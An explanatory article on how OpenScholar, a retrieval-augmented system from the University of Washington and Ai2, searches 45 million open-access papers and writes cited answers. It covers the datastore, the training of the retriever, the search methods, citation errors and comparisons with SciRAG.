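# How OpenScholar retrieves and synthesizes open-access papers to answer scientific questions

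## What OpenScholar does and the ideas it uses

OpenScholar is a computer system that answers questions about scientific research. It searches a collection of 45 million open-access papers, which anyone can read for free, and writes an answer with references. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released it in November 2024, and *Nature* published their paper about it in February 2026.

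OpenScholar is meant mainly for questions that no single paper can answer. When the team asked biomedical experts to write test questions, it gave them the example of asking which molecular mechanisms link chronic inflammation to the development of colon cancer. The answer to that question is spread across many studies. A question about how well one drug shrank tumours in a named trial was unsuitable because the paper reporting that trial contains the answer.

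In *OpenScholar*, the preprint that introduced the system, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) define the task as finding the relevant papers, bringing their findings together and writing an answer with citations next to the claims they support. Each cited paper must exist, and the citation must lead to a specific passage in it so that a reader can check the claim. A citation can easily point to a real paper that contains nothing like the claim.

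### From memory to retrieval

OpenScholar's answers are written by a language model, a program that generates text by predicting the next word from the words before it. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. Information the model can then produce without looking anything up is called parametric knowledge because it is stored in the parameters.

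A model's parametric knowledge is a poor source of references. Author lists and paper titles follow strong patterns, so a model can produce a well-formed reference on almost any subject, whether or not the paper exists. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual training and testing methods make this worse by rewarding guesses over admissions of uncertainty. In the OpenScholar team's experiments, GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, invented 78 to 90% of its references. *GhostCite* (2026) reports rates of invalid citations from 14 to 95% across 13 models.

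Invented references can be hard to spot. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of the problem, describes an earlier study in which Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand and found that the false ones often paired real authors with made-up titles. The audit also describes evidence that models are more likely to invent references on subjects with sparse training data. This is a problem for specialists, who tend to ask about such subjects.

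The other difficulty is that parametric knowledge stops when the developers finish collecting text, so a general-purpose model often has no access to later papers, as the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) points out.

Retrieval-augmented generation addresses both difficulties by fetching relevant text and giving it to the language model to write from. The term comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), in which Patrick Lewis and colleagues connected a language model to an external store of text, which they called non-parametric memory. A person can read this store, unlike the model's parameters, and Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing the store updates the information the system uses. For scientific literature, this means that the system can use a new paper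 once someone adds it to the store, and that a reference can point to text the model received.

The quality of the answers then depends heavily on what the model receives. Lead author Akari Asai told the University of Washington that in the team's early trials with Google's search data, the model might cite papers of little relevance, rely on a single paper, or draw on a blog post. The team concluded that it had to ground the answers in scientific papers. Web search is now standard in commercial products, but they still make citation errors. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 3 to 13% of the web addresses such systems cited had probably never existed.

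### The parts and the formula

OpenScholar's datastore consists of the processed collection of papers and the index that makes it searchable. The team split the main text of each paper into blocks of about 250 words and attached the paper's title to every block. The system searches for, ranks and cites these titled blocks, called passages, rather than whole papers.

OpenScholar uses embeddings because a search for matching words would miss passages that discuss the same subject in different words. An embedding is a list of hundreds of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, much as neighbouring towns have similar map coordinates.

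The retriever is the model that produces the embeddings. It processes all the passages in advance and the question when it arrives, then finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Processing the question and passages separately lets it search a huge datastore quickly, but also causes it to return passages that merely resemble the question. A second model, the reranker, processes the question and one passage together and scores the passage for relevance. Doing this for the entire datastore would take far too long, so the reranker scores only the candidates the retriever found. The generator is the language model that does the writing.

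Asai and colleagues put the core of the process in one line:

y, C = G(x, R(x, D))

In this line, x is the question and D is the datastore. The retriever R searches D for material on x, and its output, R(x, D), is a set P of N passages, written p₁ to p_N. The generator G takes x and these passages and produces the answer y and its citations C, written c₁ to c_K. Each citation corresponds to a specific passage in P.

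D is an input only to R, so the generator receives just the N retrieved passages, not the whole datastore. In the team's tests, N was five for questions about a single paper and ten for questions that needed several. Ten passages come to roughly 2,500 words, which is not much for a question about a whole field. If the decisive paper is not among them, the generator cannot use it unless a later search retrieves it.

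The formula describes ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. It has no separate symbol for the reranker, which can be treated as part of R, and it leaves out the later rounds of revision and the generator's own memory. G is required to match every citation to a passage in P, but a language model may fail to do this. In *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models*, the post with which Ai2 launched the system, Asai (2024) wrote that the team's model stays grounded in retrieved papers "by construction", but the post's list of limitations says that the system may still cite from parametric knowledge and that such a citation might match no real paper. The demo shows those citations without a link, which gives the reader some warning.

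### One question, six stages

Earlier systems had also used retrieval-augmented generation. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), the OpenScholar team added the specialised datastore and a way for the system to assess and refine its own output. The colon cancer question shows where each is used. The stages in the list come from the preprint, but the details about cancer are illustrations.

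1. Search: the retriever embeds the question and finds the closest passages in the datastore. The pipeline also queries Semantic Scholar, Ai2's search engine for academic papers, and runs a web search limited to academic sites.
2. Rank: the reranker scores each candidate against the question, and only the best go on to the generator. A passage about inflammation in arthritis might get through the first search and drop out here.
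3. Draft: the generator writes a first answer from the chosen passages, with markers that tie its statements to them.
4. Criticise: the generator writes up to three short comments on its own draft, known as self-feedback. One might point out that the draft covers a single mechanism and needs others.
5. Revise: the generator works through the comments one after another, rewriting the answer each time. If a comment calls for missing material, the generator also writes a new search query, and the pipeline fetches more passages before the rewrite.
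6. Check citations: the generator looks for scientific claims that still lack support and inserts citations to the retrieved passages.

The same model performs stages three to six. Because it writes, critiques and checks the draft, an error it cannot detect may well remain in the final answer.

### Two versions of one pipeline

None of these stages requires a particular language model, and the team ran the pipeline with more than one. OpenScholar-8B uses an 8-billion-parameter generator that the team made by further training Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. OpenScholar-GPT-4o uses GPT-4o as the generator instead and keeps the datastore, retriever, reranker and self-feedback. A result for "OpenScholar" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which generator wrote the answers.

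Other researchers can download the 8-billion-parameter model, inspect it and run it themselves. But GPT-4o is a commercial service that OpenAI may change at any time, and Asai and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their results with it hard to reproduce exactly.

ScholarQABench is the set of questions and scoring methods that the team built to test systems like OpenScholar, although Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) describes it as a spin-off version of the model. The 70% preference rate that the article appears to credit to ScholarQABench belongs to OpenScholar-GPT-4o.

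### History, releases and use

Asai led the project as a doctoral student at the University of Washington and later became a research scientist at Ai2. The senior author, Hannaneh Hajishirzi, works at both. Their co-authors included researchers at Meta, Carnegie Mellon University, Stanford University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill.

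The preprint appeared in November 2024, and Ai2 announced the system with a public demo on November 19. The team released most of what another group would need to rebuild it: the code, the trained retriever, reranker and 8-billion-parameter generator, the datastore with its index, the training data and ScholarQABench. To Asai's knowledge, no one had released a complete pipeline for a scientific assistant before. Many earlier systems relied on closed commercial models or search services, which outsiders could use but not examine.

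The first demo was much narrower than the system in the preprint. Price (2024) pointed out in *Research Tools (Prototype): University of Washington & Allen Institute for AI*, a launch-day notice for librarians, that the demo answered only from open-access computer science papers. According to the demo's own description, it had more than one million of these, compared with 45 million papers in the full datastore. Anyone who asked it a biology question that week was not really testing the system described in the preprint.

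*Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper, "Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models", on 4 February 2026. By then, more than 30,000 people had used the demo and sent it nearly 90,000 queries, Times Higher Education reported. Hajishirzi told the University of Washington that this was far more traffic than the team had expected, and that the users included colleagues and other scientists. The average was about three queries per person, though a small group may have used the demo regularly while many others tried it once. These figures don't show whether the answers were right.

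OpenScholar is now also called OpenSciLM. The *OpenSciLM* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosts the OpenScholar generator, retriever and reranker and links to the original OpenScholar demo. The copy of Ai2's launch post that Price made on launch day uses the name "Ai2 OpenScholar", but the version now on Ai2's site does not use the name in its text and links to a demo at an OpenSciLM address. The post does not explain the change.

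Ai2 has since built further systems on OpenScholar. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) traces one of them, a free question-answering application called ScholarQA, back to OpenScholar. Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025) released ScholarQA in *Organized Literature Synthesis with Attribution* and made its whole pipeline public. ScholarQA then became the report writer in Asta, Ai2's platform for scientific work. In October 2026, Ai2 open-sourced AstaBrief, a newer model from Asta, which Wiggers (2026) announced in *Open-sourcing AstaBrief, the fast report-generation model in Asta*. AstaBrief also has 8 billion parameters, and it turns a question and a set of retrieved excerpts into a cited report, a task similar to that of OpenScholar's generator.

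The other line leads to DR Tulu, an agent that repeatedly searches, reads and synthesizes. OpenScholar's feedback loop already allows a few extra searches, but the 1 December 2026 version of DR Tulu could make up to 150 calls to search and other tools in a single attempt at a question during training, according to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*.

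## The store of 45 million open-access papers

The papers in OpenScholar's datastore come from Semantic Scholar, a search engine Ai2 launched in 2015. According to *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (2023), Ai2 built the collection through partnerships with publishers and with preprint services, which host papers that authors post themselves. Ai2 also publishes the collection in machine-readable form as the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus (S2ORC). In *S2ORC* (2020), Lo, Wang and colleagues reported that the corpus held 81.1 million English-language papers from hundreds of publishers and archives, but the full text of only 8.1 million, all open access.

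OpenScholar searches a cleaned version of this material, peS2o, which Ai2 made for training language models. Soldaini and Lo (2023), in *peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC) Dataset*, started with the 11.3 million full texts that S2ORC held in January 2023 and kept about 8.3 million. Each paper had to be in English, have a title and an abstract, contain at least 500 words and five paragraphs, and date from after 1969. They excluded older papers because these often exist only as scans, and the software that converts scans to text makes errors that can't be fixed afterwards. Other rules used vocabulary to detect garbled text, such as one that removed any paper in which a single word made up 7.5% or more of the text.

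Soldaini and Lo used a program called Grobid to extract the headings and paragraphs, and they discarded figures, tables and reference lists. This leaves the clean prose that a language model needs for training, but it removes information that a search system could use. If a clinical trial reports a survival rate only in a table, a datastore made from peS2o will contain the paper without that rate.

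### Full texts and abstracts

Most entries in peS2o contain only a paper's title and abstract. Version 2, the latest that Soldaini and Lo describe in detail, has 38.97 million entries. About 30.68 million of them, or almost four in five, are abstracts, and the other 8.29 million are full texts. The full texts are much longer, so they supply about 86% of the words.

This matters for the questions OpenScholar is meant to answer, because an abstract usually states the main finding but leaves out most of the method, the exceptions and the null results. For the question about inflammation and colon cancer, an abstract might name a protein that links the two but not say whether the experiment was in mice or in patients. A system with only the abstract can cite the finding but can't give the reader much basis for judging how far to trust it.

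The number of entries also doesn't reliably indicate quality. Version 1 of peS2o had about 68 million, far more than either later version. For version 2, Soldaini and Lo added a filter to remove abstracts with stray spaces inside words (such as "A b stra ct"), a common fault in scanned text. The number of abstracts fell by almost half, while the number of full texts stayed the same.

### From paper to passages

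Asai and colleagues made the 250-word blocks by counting anything between two spaces as a word. They did not account for where sentences or arguments end, so a block from the middle of a paper may start mid-sentence and discuss "this treatment" without naming it. The paper's title supplies some of the missing context.

In version 2, the average full text has about 4,400 words and is split into 18 blocks. The average abstract has about 190 words and fits in one block.

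The index stores one embedding, or vector, for each block. Adding a paper takes little compute because the retriever embeds only the new blocks, and the existing vectors don't change.

The sources differ slightly on the number of passages. Asai and colleagues give 234 million in their preprint's description of the datastore and 237 million in its introduction, a gap of just over 1% that makes no practical difference. In Ai2's launch post, Asai rounds the number of embeddings to about 250 million.

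Soldaini and Lo don't say how many of the 45 million papers in version 3 include full text, but the passage count allows an estimate. The 234 million passages average about five per paper, far fewer than the 18 that an average full text would produce. If full texts and abstracts in version 3 are about as long as those in version 2, version 3 holds roughly 11 million full texts and 34 million abstracts. OpenScholar can therefore search the body of perhaps one in four of its papers.

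### The size of the index

The retriever's embeddings have 768 numbers each. In the usual format, a number takes up four bytes of computer memory, so a rough estimate of the size of the index is:

234,000,000 passages × 768 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 720 billion bytes, or 720 gigabytes

The text of the passages would take up additional space. A published figure for a larger collection suggests that the estimate is about right. *DS Serve* (2026), which presents a system for searching very large text collections, reports that two billion vectors of 768 numbers take up more than 5 terabytes, and the same arithmetic gives 6.1 terabytes.

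An ordinary laptop has perhaps 16 gigabytes of working memory, and a search is fast only if the vectors are in that memory rather than on a disk. Asai and colleagues warn in the notes to their code that searching the index takes a lot of memory. For their main experiments, they ran the search in advance and saved the passages it found, and the released code expects saved results by default. They also published their results from this search, so other researchers can repeat the later stages on the same questions without loading the index. Anyone with new questions needs a large server or another way to search.

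### Versions 2 and 3

The team released datastores made from two versions of peS2o. Version 3 contains 45 million papers and runs to October 2024. But the main tests used version 2, whose newest papers date from January 2023, because the team had built its benchmark and models before version 3 was ready.

| peS2o version | Newest papers | Entries | Full texts | Abstracts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
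| 1 | January 2023 | 68 million | 8.3 million | 59.5 million |
| 2 (main tests) | January 2023 | 39 million | 8.3 million | 30.7 million |
| 3 | October 2024 | 45 million | about 11 million (estimate) | about 34 million (estimate) |

So the preprint's scores come from a smaller and older store than the one in its headline. The gap in dates probably matters more than the gap in size. Experts prepared the computer science part of the benchmark in July 2024 and another part, which the team had asked them to base on the most recent literature, in September 2024. One sample question in the preprint is about using GPT-4o to filter training data. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so no paper from January 2023 or earlier can have tested it. For questions like this, OpenScholar had to rely on its live searches of Semantic Scholar and the web, which can find newer papers. The scores don't show how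 well the system would have done with version 3.

Asai and colleagues trained the retriever on version 2 of the datastore, so with version 3 it might have handled unfamiliar subjects badly and kept returning older papers. To check, they ran the same computer science questions on both versions and compared the publication years of the top 20 papers. With version 3, the retriever returned many papers from 2023 and 2024 without further training.

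This is good evidence that the team can update the datastore without rebuilding the retriever, which is one of the main attractions of the design. But the comparison measures only the papers' dates, so it doesn't show whether they were the best papers for the question or whether the answers improved. It also covers less than two years of new literature in a single field, and a retriever that works well on that might still do badly after a decade of new terms.

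### Papers behind paywalls

The datastore leaves out the text of paywalled papers. Asai writes that the team included only open-access papers to respect licences and copyright. In the preprint, the team adds that people are still debating what fair use of data means for systems that retrieve text, and leaves copyrighted papers to future work.

The team probably had little choice but to use open-access papers, because it released everything. A company can keep the papers it searches on its own servers, but anyone can download OpenScholar's passages and index, so including a subscription journal would have meant republishing its articles in 250-word pieces. Ai2's *peS2o* page on Hugging Face lists the dataset under ODC-By, an open licence that lets others reuse a database as long as they credit its source.

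According to Soldaini and Lo, Semantic Scholar had titles and abstracts for 91.1 million papers in January 2023, while S2ORC had 11.3 million full texts, or about one for every eight abstracts. Paywalls are an obvious cause of the difference, but they don't account for all of it, since some free papers will also be missing from S2ORC.

A paywalled paper may still be present as an abstract. Soldaini and Lo describe peS2o as a collection of open-access papers, but they filter abstracts by language, length, date and scanning errors, not by whether the full paper is free to read. OpenScholar's web search also takes the abstract when it finds a paper that isn't open access. So the system mostly misses the details inside paywalled papers, rather than missing the papers entirely.

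Asai warns that using only open-access papers can make answers significantly worse in fields where closed papers are more common, but doesn't name the fields. Chemistry, engineering and much of the humanities are likely examples, because researchers there have been slower than physicists and computer scientists to post free copies routinely. The size of the loss is unknown. ScholarQABench covers computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience, with no questions from engineering or the social sciences, and Asai and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to fields where access is more restricted. Someone who asks OpenScholar about polymer chemistry has less reason to trust the answer's coverage than someone who asks about language models, and the answer may not show the difference.

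The restriction also affected the team's comparison with PaperQA2, a rival system for reviewing literature. PaperQA2 works from papers that its user supplies, which can include licensed ones. Asai and colleagues could give it only papers they had access to, and they acknowledge that this may have lowered its performance.

Asai suggests that a future system could use paywalled papers responsibly by limiting how much it copies word for word and linking to the publisher's site instead. That might satisfy some publishers, but it would weaken the system's main safeguard, because readers without a subscription couldn't see the passage that is supposed to support the claim.

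### The snippet index

Ai2 has since let developers search full texts without downloading hundreds of gigabytes. The public demo used a more efficient search service than the one in the experiments, and in late 2024 Asai and colleagues announced plans to open it to other developers. Ai2 later did so through the Semantic Scholar API, an interface through which a program sends a query and gets back snippets, short extracts from matching papers.

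Singh and colleagues describe this index in their paper on ScholarQA. In 2025 it held 285.6 million passages from 11.7 million full-text papers. That paper count is close to the number of full texts that version 3 of peS2o probably contains, though it is far below the total of 45 million papers. A separate search covers the abstracts of more than 100 million papers.

The passages also differ from OpenScholar's. Each has up to 480 tokens (the words and pieces of words that language models process), or roughly 350 English words. Where possible, a passage ends at the end of a sentence or section, and it shares one sentence with the passage on either side. A claim is therefore less likely to be separated from the sentence that qualifies it than if the text were cut every 250 words.

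To save space, Singh and colleagues reduced each number in an embedding from four bytes, or 32 bits, to a single bit, which made the vectors 32 times smaller. The same method would shrink OpenScholar's 720 gigabytes to about 22, which would fit on a good desktop computer. Such heavy rounding loses information, but when the team compared several compression methods on 500 artificial questions, this one met their storage limit without a large drop in the quality of the results.

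The index also supports searches for exact words, and the ranking gives a weight of 60% to similarity of meaning and 40% to matching words. Word matching is useful for gene names, chemical formulas and other rare terms that an embedding may fail to distinguish. Users can also restrict a search by year, journal or field, for example to exclude papers published before 2020.

The snippet index is far more current than the downloadable datastores. By December 2026, version 3 of peS2o was more than two years out of date. Singh and colleagues describe the snippet index as continually updated, and according to Ai2's *asta guide*, the version of ScholarQA in Asta searches an index that is updated weekly. The guide lists the fields covered as computer science, medicine, environmental science and biology. Older paywalled papers remain closed, and the number of full texts has grown modestly. Ai2's page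 about Asta gives 12.4 million, about 6% more than the ScholarQA paper.

Frequent updates make systems harder to compare because the same question can bring back different passages a month later. A higher score may come from a better system or just from a newer index. The fixed versions of peS2o avoid this problem because anyone can rerun a test on the same papers. For its newer tools, Ai2's *Agent Tools* page offers an evaluation mode intended to let researchers compare AI agents fairly and repeat the results.

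## How candidate passages are found

For each question, OpenScholar searches its datastore, Semantic Scholar and the web. According to Asai and colleagues, these searches together return between just over a hundred and about a thousand passages. The generator starts with only five or ten of these, so the searches can return a lot of irrelevant text without much harm. Missing a good passage is worse, because the reranker can choose only from what the searches returned.

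| Search | Query | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Datastore | The question's embedding | The 100 nearest passages |
| Semantic Scholar | Keywords from the generator | Abstracts of the 10 most-cited papers for each keyword |
| Web | The question as the user wrote it | 10 results from academic sites, with full text for open-access papers |

### What each search adds and misses

The datastore search covers the full text of millions of papers, so it can find a result in the middle of a paper whose abstract never mentions it. But it can't find anything newer than the datastore, which in the main tests ended in January 2023. It may also confuse specialised terms. Izacard, Caron and colleagues point out in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (2021) that a single vector for a whole text can't capture the finer relations between its words. Two passages about different genes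 in the same family might have nearly identical embeddings. According to Asai and colleagues' notes to their code, the retriever in the public demo also matched words, which should help with such terms.

The Semantic Scholar search reaches papers outside the datastore, including recent and paywalled ones. The interface handles long questions badly, so the generator first turns the question into keywords. For the question about inflammation and colon cancer, these might include "colitis-associated cancer". Ranking the matches by citation count favours well-known work, which is useful in an overview of a field, but it also pushes down new papers that answer the question directly, because few people have had time to cite them. The search returns only abstracts, and it may miss the best papers if the generator's keywords don't include the term specialists use.

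The web search makes up for some of these gaps, though Asai and colleagues don't give a separate reason for it. It uses the original question, doesn't depend on citation counts, and can find papers that appeared after the datastore's cut-off. The pipeline sends the question to You.com, a commercial search engine, and accepts results only from academic sites such as arXiv and PubMed. At about 18 passages per full text, ten open-access papers could supply around 180 passages, more than the datastore search does.

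Ten results is still few for a broad question, and nobody outside You.com can inspect how it ranks them. Web search may have other problems too. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) compared Google Search with CompactDS, their own datastore of 1.9 billion passages from websites, books and papers. The same Google search could return different results at different times, and many of the pages it found were inaccessible because of errors or tests meant to block automated visitors. On a set of exam-style questions, a small language model averaged 48.3% without retrieval, 51.3% with Google and 55.1% with CompactDS. Lyu and colleagues still consider the two complementary, because a search engine reaches many documents, especially PDFs, that their datastore lacks. Their questions had known answers and didn't ask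 for a survey of the literature, so the scores don't show which method finds better papers.

The web search is optional in the released code and requires a You.com account, so some copies of OpenScholar probably run without it. It isn't clear how much worse they perform. Asai and colleagues tested which parts of the system matter by removing the reranker, the self-feedback, the citation check and the generator's special training one at a time, but they didn't test any of the three searches this way.

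### How the retriever learned to compare texts

The retriever has 110 million parameters, compared with the generator's 8 billion. Its file on OpenScholar's Hugging Face page is 436 megabytes, or about four bytes per parameter. An ordinary laptop can run the retriever but can't handle the index it searches.

Asai and colleagues started with Contriever, a retriever that Izacard and colleagues built at Meta. Contriever has the same design as BERT, an earlier Google model that represents text rather than writing it. For each word or piece of a word, the network produces 768 numbers, and the average over the whole text is the embedding. The model scores a question q against a passage d by taking the dot product of their embeddings, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results:

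s(q, d) = f(q) · f(d)

Here f is the network that turns text into an embedding. Contriever uses the same network for questions and passages.

Retrievers are usually trained on questions that people have matched to relevant passages. This matching takes a lot of work, especially in science, where the person doing it has to understand the papers. Izacard and colleagues avoided it by training their model on unlabelled text. From a piece of text 256 tokens long, they cut two random stretches, or crops, each covering 5 to 50% of the text (roughly 13 to 128 tokens). The model had to learn to place the two crops, called a positive pair, close together and to keep crops from other documents, called negatives, further away.

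This works because two parts of the same document usually concern the same subject, even if they use different words. The crops may also overlap, which teaches the model that shared words are evidence of a match. Izacard and colleagues compared this with an older method that removes a stretch of text and pairs it with what remains, so the two parts never overlap. On a measure of how well a retriever orders its first ten results, random crops scored 32.2 and the older method 25.9. Randomly deleting some words from each crop raised the score to 33.8, and the final model deletes 10% of the words.

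The training minimises a number called the contrastive loss:

L = −log [ exp(s(q, k₊)/τ) / ( exp(s(q, k₊)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(q, kᵢ)/τ) ) ]

Here, q is one crop, k₊ is another crop from the same document, and each kᵢ is a crop from a different document. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct match, and the loss is close to 0 when this probability is close to 1. The temperature τ, which Izacard and colleagues set at 0.05, controls how strongly the loss responds to small differences between scores. Their paper prints the formula without the logarithm used in the standard version of this loss.

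### A worked example

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how much a text is about inflammation and the other for how much it is about tumours. (The numbers in a real embedding have no such simple meanings.) One crop from a paper on colon cancer describes an inflamed colon and has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The other crop from that paper describes how a tumour grows and doesn't mention inflammation, so its embedding is (0.0, 1.0). A crop from a paper on arthritis has the embedding (1.0, 0.0).

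The scores for the first crop are:

- with the tumour crop: 0.8 × 0.0 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.60
- with the arthritis crop: 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.0 = 0.80

The arthritis crop wrongly gets the higher score. Dividing by the temperature turns the scores into 12 and 16, so the correct match gets a probability of about 0.02 and the loss is about 4.0.

Training then changes the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. After many such changes, the tumour crop might have the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Its score with the first crop is now 0.96, the probability of the correct match is also 0.96, and the loss has fallen to 0.04. With a temperature of 1, the same scores would give a probability of only 0.54, and training would continue to separate texts that the model already ranks correctly.

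Suppose a user asks how inflammation contributes to colon cancer, and the question's embedding is (0.7, 0.7). The colon cancer passage, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.98, and the arthritis passage scores 0.70. A search for only the nearest passage would return the one on colon cancer, but OpenScholar takes the nearest 100, and some of these may be about the wrong disease.

The real training used far more than one negative. Izacard and colleagues kept a queue of 131,072 embeddings from recent batches, and found that longer queues generally gave better results. The difficulty with a queue is that the network changes during training, so older embeddings stop being comparable with new ones. They therefore used a second copy of the network to embed the texts for the queue, and updated it slowly:

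θₖ ← 0.9995 θₖ + 0.0005 θ_q

Here θ_q stands for the parameters of the main network and θₖ for those of the slow copy. At each step, the copy's parameters move only 0.05% of the way towards the main network's, which keeps the embeddings in the queue consistent.

### Further training on scientific papers

Contriever learned from Wikipedia and general web pages, which might be a problem for a scientific system. Izacard and colleagues measured its recall, the share of relevant documents that a search returns, in the first 100 results. Contriever did better than BM25, a standard method based on matching words, on 11 of 15 collections. But on a collection of COVID-19 research, Contriever scored 17.2 and BM25 scored 49.8. Izacard and colleagues suggest that this was because Contriever's training text predated the pandemic.

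Asai and colleagues continued training Contriever on a mixture of peS2o version 2, news articles and Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical and scientific text. They ran 500,000 steps of 4,096 examples each, about 2 billion examples in total. Contriever's original training had the same number of steps but half as many examples per step. Like the original training, the new training used no labels, so the retriever could learn scientific vocabulary without anyone writing questions about millions of papers.

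This probably helps, but the preprint doesn't compare the finished retriever with plain Contriever, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Labelled questions might have helped as well. When Izacard and colleagues trained Contriever further on questions from a web search engine, its recall on the COVID-19 collection rose from 17.2 to 40.7, even though the questions weren't specifically about COVID-19.

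The method also limits what the retriever can learn. It is trained on pairs of crops from the same paper, so it learns to recognize texts that share a subject, but not which of two papers came first, which is more reliable, or whether a passage answers a question or only raises it.

### Exact and approximate search

Once the retriever has embedded the question, the system searches 234 million passages for the ones nearest to it. An exact search scores every passage and keeps the best 100. It can't miss a close match, but each question takes about 180 billion multiplications (234 million passages times 768 numbers), and the computer has to read the whole 720-gigabyte index.

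An approximate search saves time and memory by accepting some errors. The method that Lyu and colleagues used for CompactDS has two parts:

1. Before any questions arrive, it groups the vectors into clusters. A search then examines only the clusters nearest to the question.
2. It cuts each vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the code of a similar piece from a fixed list. A vector then takes up much less space, but the scores are slightly wrong.

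The clusters can cause the search to miss a good passage. For example, a passage about inflammation and colon cancer might belong to a cluster made up mostly of immunology. If the question is closer to several clusters about cancer, the search may never examine that passage. This probably affects research that connects two fields more than research central to one. Compression does less damage because a system can correct the errors it causes afterwards. CompactDS rescores the best 1,000 candidates from the approximate search using full-size vectors stored on disk.

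Lyu and colleagues reduced the memory needed from 5.4 terabytes to 456 gigabytes, and searches took less than a second. They measured the effect on the exam-style questions, with ten passages for each:

| Search method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 48.3% |
| Approximate, 125 gigabytes | 53.4% |
| Approximate, 456 gigabytes | 53.8% |
| Approximate, 456 gigabytes, then rescored with full-size Contriever vectors | 53.6% |
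| Approximate, 456 gigabytes, then rescored with a larger embedding model | 55.1% |

Compressing the index to about a quarter of its size lowered performance by less than half a percentage point. Rescoring with full-size vectors from the same model did not improve results, so the compression errors seem to have done little harm. Using a better embedding model helped more than calculating similarity more precisely.

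These figures are only indirect evidence about recall, because a language model can answer an exam question without the passage that the search missed. Rescoring can't recover a passage that was never among the 1,000 candidates. A missing paper matters more in a literature review, where it leaves a gap in the answer. CompactDS also mixes papers with many other kinds of text, so results might differ for an index of papers alone.

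The preprint describes OpenScholar's own method only as a nearest-neighbour search, without specifying whether it is exact or approximate. Its large memory requirement suggests that it uses full-size vectors, which an exact search requires. If the search is exact, approximation doesn't cause it to miss papers.

### Missing the original paper

The nearest passages aren't always from the papers that a specialist would cite. In the launch post, Asai warns that the system may cite a paper that merely mentions a method instead of the paper that proposed it. One of the demo's answers, about planning a robot's route or sequence of movements, left out the paper that first identified edge evaluation, the step of checking whether a possible movement is valid, as the main bottleneck.

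Some of the papers OpenScholar cites are out of date. When someone asked about large foundation models in robotics, the answer cited a paper on a model with 307 million parameters. The largest at the time, RT-2, had 55 billion.

The experts who compared OpenScholar's answers with human ones similarly complained that the papers it suggested were sometimes old or less relevant than more representative work. It is hard to tell how common this was. Asai and colleagues analysed 59 of the experts' written explanations and found that 9%, or about five, gave citations as a reason for preferring one answer. But the experts may have ignored many weak citations when judging the answer as a whole, and some of the five may have been praising the citations.

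The design of the search makes this weakness likely. A successful method has one original paper and perhaps hundreds of later papers that describe it in a sentence or two. The retriever scores all these passages by subject, so the later ones can fill most of the 100 places. Later authors may also describe the method more clearly, or use a name it didn't have when the original paper came out. If the original is behind a paywall, the datastore has at most its abstract.

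Ranking by citation count helps find original papers, which tend to collect many citations, but it makes the problem of dated work worse. Favoring recent papers would have the opposite effect. Asai and colleagues suggest using both publication dates and citation networks, the records of which papers cite which. A passage that mentions a method usually cites the paper that introduced it, so following that citation should lead to the original. Newer work can then be found among the papers that cite the original. OpenScholar can't follow these links using the text in its datastore, because peS2o leaves out the reference lists.

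### SciRAG and citation links

Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SciRAG*, built a system that follows these links. They presented it at EACL, a conference on language technology, in March 2026. SciRAG starts with a search of OpenScholar's datastore and uses GPT-4o for all its reasoning and writing. It then goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4o judges whether the papers from the first search are enough to answer the question.
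2. If they aren't, SciRAG adds papers that they cite and papers that cite them. It goes only one link away in each direction.
3. GPT-4o reads the abstracts and labels their parts as theory, experiment, method or application.
4. It works out how the papers are connected, for example that one paper's theory supports another's experiment, and removes papers with weak or irrelevant connections.
5. It ranks the papers that remain, and the best go forward to the answer.

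Following one citation should often be enough to get from a paper that mentions a method to the one that proposed it, unless the first paper cites only a review. Following longer chains of citations would bring in a huge number of papers, because thousands of papers can cite a single famous one.

Unlike OpenScholar, SciRAG also plans an outline before writing and divides a question into smaller ones, which it can search in sequence or in parallel.

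SciRAG scored 69.0 for correctness on the computer science questions in ScholarQABench, compared with 57.7 for OpenScholar-GPT-4o. It also answered 84.1% of yes-or-no questions about biomedical research correctly, compared with 74.8% for OpenScholar-GPT-4o. Both systems used GPT-4o, so a stronger language model doesn't explain the difference.

A newer collection of papers might explain part of it. Ding and colleagues say that both systems used the same datastore of more than 45 million papers, which matches version 3. But their scores for OpenScholar are identical to those in the preprint, which used the smaller version 2. They seem to have copied the old scores instead of running OpenScholar again. If so, SciRAG's datastore search had access to papers from almost two more years.

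The results also don't show how much of the gain came from citation links, because none of the reduced versions of SciRAG that Ding and colleagues tested left out only the links. The most informative version replaced GPT-4o's ranking with an ordinary ranking by embeddings. Its score on the computer science questions fell to 58.6, barely above OpenScholar's. If this version still followed citation links, as the description implies, the links alone added little. Their value may depend on a model that can pick out the few useful papers among the many they bring in. Removing the outline planner reduced the score even more, to 52.1.

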